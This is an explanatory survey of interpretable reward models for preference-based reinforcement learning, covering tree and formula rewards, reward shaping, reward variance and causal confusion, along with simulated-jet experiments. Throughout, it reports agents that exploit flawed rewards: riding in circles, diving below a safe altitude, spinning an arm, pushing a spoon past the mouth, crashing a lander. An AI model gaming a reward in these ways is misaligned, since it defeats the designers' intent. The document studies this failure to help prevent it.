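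The result holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the boxes, so better search would not remove the problem. The problem arises because each leaf's value is calculated only from cases in that leaf, so data from one region don't help estimate the same slope elsewhere. The proof assumes separate data for choosing the tests and for setting the leaf values, but in Tan and colleagues' simulations, ordinary trees that used the same data for both improved at a similarly slow rate.

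### Oblique and soft trees

An oblique tree tests a weighted combination of features, for example whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is below 1.2. For the sum of *d* features, every test can use the same combination, and *d*/(2*e*) leaves are enough for an error of *e*. With three features and an error of 0.1, an oblique tree needs 15 leaves and an axis-aligned tree needs 3,375. The oblique tree is pointless for this reward, because it only rounds off a weighted sum that people could read directly. It is more useful when the reward bends or jumps along a few combinations.

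*Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (O'Reilly, 2024) proves that when the target depends on a combination of features, axis-aligned trees that place their cuts at random learn more slowly than the best possible method, however often they cut each feature. Oblique trees with random cuts can reach the best possible rate if their directions are close enough to those the target depends on.

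*Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2022) studies sums of curves, each applied to a weighted combination of features. These sums include all neural networks with one hidden layer. Under suitable conditions, oblique trees predict such functions about as accurately as neural networks do. The paper concludes that interpretability does not always require sacrificing accuracy.

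That conclusion depends on counting an oblique tree as readable. With 30 features, an axis-aligned tree with 20 leaves contains 19 feature names, 19 thresholds and 20 rewards. An oblique tree of the same size replaces the feature names with up to 570 weights, for a total of up to 609 numbers. A network with one layer of 64 units on the same inputs has 2,049. The oblique tree is smaller than the network, but a reader would struggle to say what any of its tests means.

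Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *CART-ELC* (2025) describes oblique trees as shallower and still fairly interpretable. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) warns that the usual measure of size for oblique rules mainly reflects the memory needed to store them, not the effort of following them. A sensible compromise, which *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) discusses, is to allow at most two features per test, so that a reader can plot each boundary. A feature list can also include combinations of raw quantities. Bewley and colleagues' list includes the difference between the two jets' altitudes, so a test on that feature is an oblique test on two raw quantities.

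The best oblique test is also harder to find. Cattaneo and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always solve it in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With 1,000 cases and three features, an exhaustive search needs at most 3,000 evaluations for an axis-aligned test and about 1.3 billion for an oblique one.

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. Take a single test of whether distance is below 30, with leaf rewards of −3 and −25:

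P(near) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × (30 − distance)))

reward = −3 × P(near) − 25 × (1 − P(near))

With two leaves, the soft tree produces a sloping reward, −12.9 at distance 29 and −6.1 at distance 21, so the agent gains by approaching. A hard tree would give −3 at both distances. The soft trees in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) are also oblique, because their tests can combine all the inputs.

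Soft trees are harder to interpret because every leaf contributes to every reward. Tracing one score in a 20-leaf soft tree means combining the results of 19 tests, while a balanced hard tree of the same size needs four or five. Kalra and Brown acknowledge that this soft output loses interpretability. Their alternative, hard output, uses only the leaf with the highest probability, so the reward changes in steps again.

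### Formulas and programs

A program can express any reward that a computer can calculate, but that program may not be interpretable, since a neural network is a program too. Interpretability depends on whether a short program for the reward exists and whether anyone can find it.

Most conceivable rewards can't be computed by a short program. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion states, so there are about 2^(1 billion) ways to assign each state a reward of 0 or 1. There are only 2^7,000 programs of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 128, so almost all of those rewards need a longer program. But people don't want random rewards, and the rewards they write by hand are usually short, like the full chase reward, which takes one line.

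Finding a short formula is a separate problem. With 30 features and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 260 million ways to write a formula with three operations and about 3 × 10^13 ways to write one with five, even without constants. Many are equivalent, but the number still grows too fast for exhaustive search. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that finding the best-fitting formula is NP-hard, and *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) gives a proof that covers more complex expressions. These worst-case results don't rule out finding a good formula for a particular reward, especially if the search starts from a description of the task.

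A search can also fail to find an accurate tree even when one exists. Suppose a landing aid should give 1 point when the wheels are down on the ground or up in the air, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves can represent this reward exactly. But splitting on either feature alone gives both branches an average reward of 0.5, so an algorithm that stops when no single split improves the fit, as Bewley and colleagues' does, would never make the first split.

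### Raw pixels

With camera images, the inputs are thousands of brightness values instead of named features, and each value means little alone. For example, a reward might need to be higher when the two lit pixels in a row of four are neighbours. A weighted sum that scores pixels 1 and 2 above pixels 1 and 3 must give pixel 2 more weight than pixel 3, but scoring pixels 3 and 4 above pixels 2 and 4 requires the opposite. No weighted sum of the pixels can therefore represent even this simple idea of closeness.

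An axis-aligned tree could represent a reward based on the distance between objects in a four-pixel image, but not in a realistic one. A tree with 20 leaves has 19 tests, so it uses at most 19 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 image. It gives the same reward to all images that have the same values at those pixels, wherever the objects are. A program can in principle locate the objects and measure the distance between them, but most of the program would be an object detector, which is hard to write by hand or find by search.

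Neural networks cope better because they can apply the same small pattern detector across the whole image. For larger images, Kalra and Brown put a layer of such detectors inside each test of their tree. A reader can still follow the route to a leaf, but each test is now a small network. Another solution is to have a network extract named features, which a readable reward then combines. People can read how the reward uses a feature such as "distance to the target", but not how the network measures it.

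### A lower bound for coarse representations

All the results so far assume one true reward, which may not exist when many people supply the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses what that means for coarse models. In its setting, a reward model scores a language model's responses to a prompt. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must therefore get the same score. A 20-leaf tree that scores whole responses is an extremely coarse representation, with only 20 possible values.

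They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with personal scores for the responses. The pooled preference for a pair is the average of the annotators' choice probabilities. The excess loss is the amount by which the reward model's cross-entropy loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled preference. It splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

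Embedding loss is the information lost by merging responses that people judge differently. Agreement cost arises because pooled preferences can go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No single score can reproduce a circle. The main theorem puts a floor under the total:

excess loss ≥ 2*E* + (ℓ²/2) × *C*

*E* is the mean squared difference between the pooled preferences before and after merging. *C* is the probability that three random responses form a circle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a margin δ, with less weight on more lopsided circles. The factor ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As representations get richer, *E* can only fall and a lower bound on *C* can only rise, provided each representation keeps all the distinctions of the one before.

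The theorem does not show that coarse reward models can fit preferences better. In Dong and colleagues' own example, three responses form a circle, and each beats the next one two thirds of the time. If the representation separates all three, the best reward is constant, and its excess loss of about 0.038 is all agreement cost. If the representation merges two of them, every pooled preference is one half, and the same 0.038 becomes embedding loss. With δ = 1/6, the theorem's floor rises from 0.012 in the first case to 0.037 in the second, although the best achievable loss is the same.

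More generally, a model that adds distinctions to a simpler one can still represent every reward function the simpler one can, so its best possible fit is at least as good. In experiments on synthetic data, jokes, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. When the representations are nested in this way, such a minimum must come from how the rewards were fitted or estimated, not from what the models can represent.

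The theorem also covers only rewards whose predicted preference for each pair is no further from one half than the pooled preference after merging. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best-fitting reward may violate it. Whenever annotators split evenly between two responses, the condition forces their rewards to be equal, even if one does much better against all the other responses.

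A coarse readable model cannot avoid the embedding loss, whatever scores it assigns. But even a neural baseline cannot avoid the loss from circular preferences, so a finer model may gain little when annotators' preferences are circular. A single consistent judge, such as each simulated judge in the jet experiments, has no circular preferences, so this reason for accepting a coarse model does not apply.

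### From errors in reward to losses in return

Knowing what a reward model cannot represent is less informative about the trained policy than it seems. But if the learned reward is within *e* of the true reward in every state, the learned and true returns of any *T*-step trajectory differ by at most *Te*. The learned reward can therefore overestimate the return of the policy it ranks highest by at most *Te* and underestimate that of the truly best policy by at most *Te*, so choosing the highest-ranked policy loses at most 2*Te* of true return. With *e* = 0.1 and 20 steps, the loss is at most 4 points.

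However, a large error in reward need not cause a large loss in return. Over distances from 0 to 40, a constant reward of −10 has a worst-case error of 10 and gives the agent nothing to learn from. A tree that gives 0 between 19 and 21 and −10 elsewhere has the same worst-case error, but the best policy under it flies to within a unit of the right distance and stays there, losing at most one point per step from then on. An agent might not discover this policy, though, because the tree's reward is flat everywhere outside that band.

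## Why better prediction of preferences need not give a better policy

In the jet experiments, some trees predicted preferences better than others but trained worse policies. Conversely, a reward with wrong values at every step can train a perfect policy. The bound on lost return in the last section rules out neither case. It depends on the largest error in any state, whereas preference accuracy is an average over whichever comparisons someone collected.

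### Wrong rewards that do no harm

The best-known result about harmless changes to a reward is the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add this term to the reward for every step:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the new reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one.

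The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). The terms added along a trajectory are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, which sum to the last potential minus the first. If every episode ends at a goal with potential zero, that sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The full proof, which Klassen (2016) goes through in lecture slides on the paper, uses the best return achievable after each action. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s) for every action available in state s, so it doesn't change which action is best.

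In a three-by-three grid, for example, the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner, four moves away. The true reward is −1 per move. If the potential is minus the number of moves still needed, a move towards the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away earns −1 − 1 = −2.

| Route | Return under the true reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 4 moves | −4 | 0 |
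| One move back, 6 moves | −6 | −2 |
| Two moves back, 8 moves | −8 | −4 |

The two rewards give every move a different value, yet their returns always differ by exactly four, and the direct route is best under both. The shaped reward can still score poorly on preference accuracy if the judge compares short clips. The true reward gives −1 to a clip with one move away from the goal and −2 to a clip with two moves towards it, so the judge prefers the first. The shaped reward gives them −2 and 0, reversing the order.

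The form of the added term matters. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal but forgets to subtract 3 for each move away. If a move forward then earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, an agent can gain a point per round trip indefinitely by going back and forth, so it has no incentive to finish. Klassen quotes a case from 1998 in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal and not punished for driving away, rode in circles around the starting point.

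Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is safe in every environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

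This gives readable models some room for error, but less than it first appears. Shaping depends on two successive states, so a tree or weighted sum that scores one state at a time usually can't express it. Such a model can express shaping if one of its features measures change, as closing speed does in the jet tasks.

### Correct rewards that make learning slow

On a much larger grid, where the true reward is −1 per move, every move earns the same until the agent first reaches the goal, so its early rewards do not distinguish good moves from bad ones. The shaped reward distinguishes them from the first move. In the gridworld tests that Klassen describes, the potential was an estimate of the number of moves left, and agents learned faster with it. The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, as it is in the small grid.

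The benefit of shaping depends on the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run and found only a marginal gain in learning speed.

Perfect preference accuracy doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study language models, where the policy is the model that writes responses. They show that training speed depends on reward variance, meaning how much the scores differ among the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Standard training makes an output more likely in proportion to

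probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

If all the likely outputs score about the same, each of these terms is close to zero. In the invented example below, the policy produces A, B and C equally often and almost never produces D.

| Output | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

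Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Model 2 reverses A and B, so its accuracy is 83%. But C exceeds the average reward by only 0.01 under model 1 and by 0.5 under model 2. Training therefore initially moves the policy towards C 50 times faster with the less accurate model. Rescaling the rewards would not remove this difference, because both models use the full range from −1 to 1.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. They also construct cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long, while training with one that misranks almost every pair is fast because it scores a single good output far above the rest.

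In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a strong existing reward model served as the true reward. Five learned reward models each ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but compressed its scores, so it had 100% accuracy and the lowest variance. A language model trained on this sixth reward improved significantly more slowly by the true reward than models trained on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them with deliberately compressed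 scores, so the negative sign should not be taken as a general rule, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. When training used a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Accuracy also matters more for other uses of a reward model. If a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

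The theory extends to other reinforcement learning tasks whose policies choose actions by probability in the same way. Small trees seem especially vulnerable to the problem. If everything the current policy does falls into one leaf of a hard tree, the reward variance is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, no matter how well the tree ranks trajectories from a wider range of skill.

### Small average errors and large losses

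Training for longer can make up for slow learning, but some accurate rewards lead to bad policies however long the agent trains. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average difference from the true reward over the data, divided by the true reward's range. Regret is how much lower a policy's return is than the best policy's.

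They prove one reassuring result and one worrying one. If the data cover every action in every state with some probability above zero, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still have an optimal policy with high regret. The idea of the second proof is to build such a reward model directly:

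1. Pick a policy that does badly by the true reward.
2. Choose data in which the states and actions of this policy are very rare.
3. Let the learned reward equal the true reward everywhere except in those rare cases, and give them the highest reward of all.

The learned reward has a tiny average error because it is wrong only where there is hardly any data, but the bad policy is the best one under that reward.

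In the jet chase, a learned reward with a small average error can still produce a much worse policy. Suppose distances run from 0 to 40, so the cut-down true reward runs from 0 to −120, and the jet is below altitude 50 in one state out of a thousand. Suppose also that the learned reward is exactly right above that altitude but gives 10 points below it. It is wrong by at most 130 points in a thousandth of the states, so its average error is at most 0.13, about a thousandth of the range. An agent trained on it dives and stays below that altitude, losing at least 100 points of true reward per step.

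The mistake would hardly lower preference accuracy. At most 2% of twenty-step trajectories contain a low state, so at most 4% of comparisons include such a trajectory. If the judge makes no errors, this disastrous reward ranks at least 96% of pairs correctly.

The two results are compatible because more data would eventually expose the error. But the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest cases that matter, and in a large environment many of those cases never appear in any dataset people could afford to label. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, as language-model training commonly does.

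An interpretable reward model can lead to a poor policy even when it can represent the true reward exactly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four actions whose true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner fits weights to the same features by the usual Bradley-Terry method, so its approximation error is zero. Choosing the action with the highest learned reward still loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. A cautious variant lowers the estimated reward of actions that the comparisons cover poorly, and its loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would not provide this correction for poor coverage.

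Accuracy would be a better guide to policy quality if a reward model's mistakes were independent random noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) works out how accuracy should relate to the harm from optimising a learned reward in that case, and finds reward models that depart from this relationship. Systematic mistakes are the dangerous ones because an agent can seek them out.

### High accuracy and failed policies in robot tasks

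*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest experimental evidence. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that accompanies success in the data without causing it. The main simulated tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), bringing food to a person's mouth with a spoon (Feeding), and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). The experiments also included Lunar Lander.

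To get trajectories of varied quality, they trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. An error-free simulated judge compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories. The table shows the results beside those of agents trained on the true reward.

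| Task | Test preference accuracy | Return, learned reward | Return, true reward | Success, learned vs true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% vs 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% vs 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% vs 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −747.1 | 178.6 | no success measure |

In all four tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training can't explain these failures. In a fifth task, HalfCheetah, policy training was at fault. With the full dataset, the reward model reached 99.7% accuracy on validation data and correctly scored the better policy higher, but the agent trained on it earned only 1,237 points, against 3,447 for the better policy.

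Accuracy and policy performance sometimes improved together. On Feeding, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 89% to 98% and success from 6% to 60%. On Reacher, the same increase raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The mismatch was greater with noisy labels. When a simulated judge sometimes chose the worse trajectory, test accuracy was at least as high as with an error-free judge, but the policies were far worse.

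In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted preferences about as well as the distance did. The network learned the signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The network could have represented the right reward, but the comparisons did little to distinguish it from the wrong one. A weighted sum of raw positions would have had to make the same mistake, since it cannot favour a middle value, but a reader could at least have noticed that the reward kept rising beyond the mouth.

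### Distractor features and model size

On Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint angles and angular velocities. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically, and the policy got worse as Tien and colleagues left more of them in. Removal did not help on Feeding, because the signed difference belongs to a feature that does matter.

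Leaving out a relevant feature was just as harmful. When the Feeding reward model had no information about where the food went, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. On Itch Scratching, the reward model had all the low-level information it needed, but adding data, enlarging the network and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added a single feature recording whether a scratch had taken place.

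These results matter for comparisons with readable models because a feature list chosen by people removes distractors and may include the equivalent of the "scratched" feature. If only the readable model uses that list, a better return may come from the list rather than the model's form.

Smaller models might also be safer because they have less capacity to pick up accidental patterns, but Tien and colleagues' evidence is mixed. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to train worse policies. With 52,326, increasing network size steadily helped on Feeding, while on Reacher it helped at first and then led to worse results than the smallest network. In one test, a larger network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than the standard network on the training states (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the agent visited (0.707 against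 0.598). That fits the idea that extra capacity improves accuracy on the training data but not on the states the agent reaches. However, agents trained with the smaller, standard network did not consistently stay closer to the training data. On Reacher, they scored slightly worse on a measure of how far they strayed from it (64 against 58).

Even the standard network has about 10,000 parameters on Reacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about a tree with 20 leaves. Kalra and Brown saw causal confusion in trees too, on Atari games, so a small, readable model is not necessarily immune.

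### Adding reasons to preferences

If a dataset fits both a right and a wrong explanation, one remedy is to choose the comparisons better. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small gridworlds with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still when the agent stops. In the data it stops mostly at the goal, so a reward for still water looks right. Their method picks the trajectory whose ranking would reduce the model's uncertainty most, and places it in a full ordering. On a grid with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons. The evidence is modest, because each method had only five runs and the differences came mainly from how many of the five learned the wrong goal. Just collecting comparisons from the newly trained agent may not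 be enough. Tien and colleagues tried that in a preliminary test with 50 rounds of updates, and the policies remained poor.

Another remedy is to ask the judge for the reason behind each preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated robot that must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour, so size and colour explain the preferences equally well. Each comparison therefore comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. Training then makes the part of a trajectory's score that lies along this direction account for the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rest of the score to be equal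 for the two trajectories.

The test swaps the colours. In the two-task experiment, an ordinary reward model trained without reasons ranked 95% of picking comparisons correctly before the swap and 60% after it. With reasons, the figures were 99% and 82%. With camera images, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 87% to 17%, far below chance, while the model trained with reasons scored 71% after the swap. Policies trained on the rewards showed a similar pattern. In a four-task version, however, reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%. A program wrote all the reasons, and people's reasons might be vague or wrong.

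Hwang and colleagues' reward model is a neural network, but their method may also be useful for interpretable reward models. When a model has named features, a judge's reason could be used to identify the feature that should get the weight.

### What a fair test has to measure

To test whether readable rewards reduce performance, researchers have to train policies. They should train agents on the readable model, the neural baseline and the true reward, using the same algorithm and several runs for each, and score every agent by the true reward. They should report returns at more than one point in training, since the ranking of reward models can change.

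Tien and colleagues' check helps to tell whether a poor return comes from the learned reward or from policy training. If the learned reward scores the failed policy above one trained on the true reward, the learned reward is at fault. If it scores the failed policy lower, the agent has not found the behaviour that the learned reward scores highest, so policy training is the first thing to suspect. A readable model that yields flat rewards could fail in this second way even if the policy it scores highest is excellent.

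Where the true reward is known, researchers can also compare the learned reward with it directly. The raw difference between their values is a poor measure because doubling every reward changes the values but not the best policy. STARC metrics remove the effects of shaping and scale before measuring the distance, and Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. The calculation requires information about how the environment responds to actions, which a simulator can supply.

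Preference accuracy is more informative when the comparisons include trajectories from the trained agents as well as from the original data. The colour-swap experiment shows how much the result can change. Both models also need the same features and comparisons. Where researchers can report only preference accuracy, as with most human-labelled text, they can establish which model predicts people's choices better, but not which would train the better policy.

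## Experiments with decision trees in simulated flight

Researchers at the University of Bristol and the technology company Thales ran one of the few experiments that meet most of these conditions. They trained agents to fly a simulated jet using small reward trees, neural reward models or the true reward. They used the same planning algorithm for every agent and scored them all with the true reward. Agents trained with neural models did better than those trained with trees on all three tasks, though on one of them the difference was small.

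### The first reward trees

Bewley and Lecue (2022) first applied the method to four simpler tasks in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, which they first circulated in December 2021. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, Lunar Lander, steering a dot through a maze past "lava" to "food" (FoodLava), and driving a small car around obstacles to a goal (RoboCar). They learned each reward tree from 600 to 620 comparisons, roughly an hour's work for one person.

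With a simulated judge and a fixed set of trajectories, agents trained on the trees did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in the pendulum and RoboCar tasks, and slightly worse in the other two. One of those two was FoodLava, where the true reward is 1 in the food area, −1 in the lava and 0 elsewhere. The learned tree had nine leaves, and its area of high reward extended too far below the food, so some agents stopped short. A tree with four leaves can represent the true reward exactly, so the error came from the data or the fitting rather than the form of the model.

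Bewley and Lecue also collected preferences from 62 people, who each made ten comparisons per task. The trees learned from these preferences worked nearly as well as the simulated judge's on Lunar Lander and the pendulum, but failed on FoodLava and RoboCar. The researchers found the cause of the RoboCar failure by reading the tree, which penalised the car for leaving a narrow strip straight ahead of its starting point and in places rewarded it for facing away from the goal. In most successful trajectories in the data, the car had simply driven forward, so this was another case of causal confusion.

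In the final test, one of the two researchers judged trajectories while the agent was still learning. When they froze the Lunar Lander reward after 100 episodes, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. They then spread the same number of comparisons over 190 episodes. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer.

These tests show that small trees, sometimes learned from real people's preferences, can train competent agents. None of the tests included a neural reward model, so they don't show whether a network would have done better with the same comparisons.

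### Three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues added the neural baseline in their aircraft study, first reported in 2022. Bewley, Lawry and Richards report the same regret ratios in a revised account, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

In Follow, another jet flies in a straight line, and the agent has to turn around and join it. Chase is the pursuit described in the first section. In Land, the agent approaches a runway from a random position. The true rewards, with some names shortened, were:

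```
Follow = -(distance + 0.05*closing_speed + 10*up_error)

Chase  = -(abs(distance - 20) + 10*sight_error + 5*abs_roll
           + 100*[altitude < 50])

Land   = -(0.05*side_offset + 0.05*altitude + heading_error
           + abs_roll + 0.5*pitch_error
           + 0.25*(yaw_rate + roll_rate + pitch_rate)
           + 0.1*g_force + 0.025*thrust + 0.05*thrust_change
           + [moving_away] + 2*[climbing]
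           + [side_offset > 10] + 10*[altitude < 0.6])
```

Here `up_error` is the angle between the two jets' upward axes, and `sight_error` is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction of its target. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting these formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable. They see the difficulty of this work as a reason to learn rewards instead.

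After each episode, the simulated judge compared the new trajectory with about five earlier ones, and the researchers updated the reward model. Each run lasted 200 episodes and used 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers did ten runs for each combination of task and model. The neural baseline had three layers of 256 units and about 140,000 parameters. It received the same 30 features as the trees, and the researchers chose its comparisons in the same way.

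The agent chose its actions using PETS, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the aircraft's physics, rather than learning a policy by trial and error. At each step, PETS simulates many sequences of ten actions, scores them with the reward model, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Planning ahead probably helps trees, because the planner may find a leaf with a higher reward several steps ahead even where the reward is flat.

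Bewley and colleagues also tried soft actor-critic on the Follow task. This standard algorithm learns without a model of the physics, and it needed about 50,000 episodes to do as well as PETS did in 200. The older of the two kinds of tree they tested seemed to be the best reward model in short runs and the worst in long ones. They had time to check this on only one task, but it suggests that the main results could differ with another algorithm.

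### How the splitting rule changes a tree

Fitting a tree to comparisons takes four steps:

1. Estimate a return for each whole trajectory from the judge's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Divide each estimate equally among the trajectory's steps, and set the reward of each leaf to the average over all the steps that fall in it.
3. Grow the tree by adding one test at a time.
4. Prune it by removing tests that do too little to justify the extra leaf.

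The second step is crude because it divides each trajectory's return equally among its steps. Trajectory C in the first section flew well for two steps and dropped too low at the third, for a return of −110. The method assigns −36.7 to each step, so the two good steps get the same value as the bad one. With many trajectories, such errors partly average out. Bewley and Lecue had tried fitting all the leaf rewards jointly by least squares, but this gave extreme values to leaves that only a few very good or very bad trajectories had visited.

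The third step requires a rule for choosing the next test. Bewley and Lecue's original rule picks the test that most reduces the variance of the estimates within leaves, as ordinary regression trees do. The aircraft study introduced a rule that picks the test that minimizes the number of the judge's comparisons the tree predicts incorrectly.

The rules can disagree. Suppose five trajectories of equal length have estimated returns per step of −20, −12, −3, −2 and −1. The first two stay far from the target and the other three stay near it. The tree's only test so far separates far from near, and the judge has compared all ten pairs. The tree ranks the six far-near pairs correctly. The other four count as errors because the tree gives both trajectories in each pair the same return.

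| Next test separates | Reduction in squared error | Comparisons correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −20 from −12 | 32 | 7 of 10 |
| −3 from −2 and −1 | 1.5 | 8 of 10 |

The variance rule chooses the first test because the two bad trajectories differ so much, while the comparison rule chooses the second because it corrects more rankings. Only the second test is useful for an agent that already stays near the target. The comparison rule doesn't always favour distinctions between good trajectories, but the agents in the study improved well before the 200 episodes were over, so many of the later comparisons would have been between good flights. This may explain why the comparison rule trained better agents.

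The variance rule also tended to grow large trees early in training, when there were few comparisons to fit. The comparison rule added leaves more slowly. Bewley and colleagues tried a third rule based on the cross-entropy loss, but found it much slower and more prone to overfitting.

### How much return the trees lost

The table gives the median oracle regret ratio over ten runs (lower is better), with the best run in brackets.

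| Task | Neural network | Tree, comparison rule | Tree, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

In median performance, the better tree trailed the network by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The gap was clear on Follow, but on Chase and Land the interquartile ranges of the runs overlapped during training, so the difference was not large compared with the variation between runs.

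Changing the splitting rule mattered about as much as changing from a tree to a network. The newer rule cut the trees' median regret by more than half on Follow and by about two thirds on Chase. It made little difference on Land, where the best runs of the two rules were practically equal. Both kinds of tree have the same form, so at least part of the older trees' disadvantage came from how the learner searched for them. A better search might also reduce the remaining gap, and Bewley and colleagues recommend moving beyond rules that choose one test at a time.

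The best runs are weaker evidence than the medians, since picking the best of ten makes any model look better. Still, agents trained with the best tree for Chase slightly outperformed those trained with the true reward. A small tree can therefore be good enough on that task, even if the method does not reliably find one.

In plots of 500 flights from the best run of each model, flights by agents with network reward models were almost indistinguishable from those by agents with the true reward. The better tree's flights on Follow were also almost indistinguishable from these, despite its higher regret. (The 2022 text gives this tree a ratio of 0.158, which is the other tree's figure in the table, and the 2023 version omits the number.) With the variance rule, some Follow agents never reached the other jet. On Chase, agents trained on the better tree dropped below the safe altitude in only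 eight of 500 flights.

### Better predictions without better flying

On Follow and Land, the trees grown with the comparison rule predicted more of the judge's choices correctly than the networks did, but the agents trained with the trees had higher regret. The last section explained this kind of mismatch between accuracy and return, but the way accuracy was measured also contributed here. It was measured on the comparisons the models had learned from, not on new ones, and the comparison rule directly minimises the number of errors on those comparisons, whereas the networks minimised cross-entropy loss.

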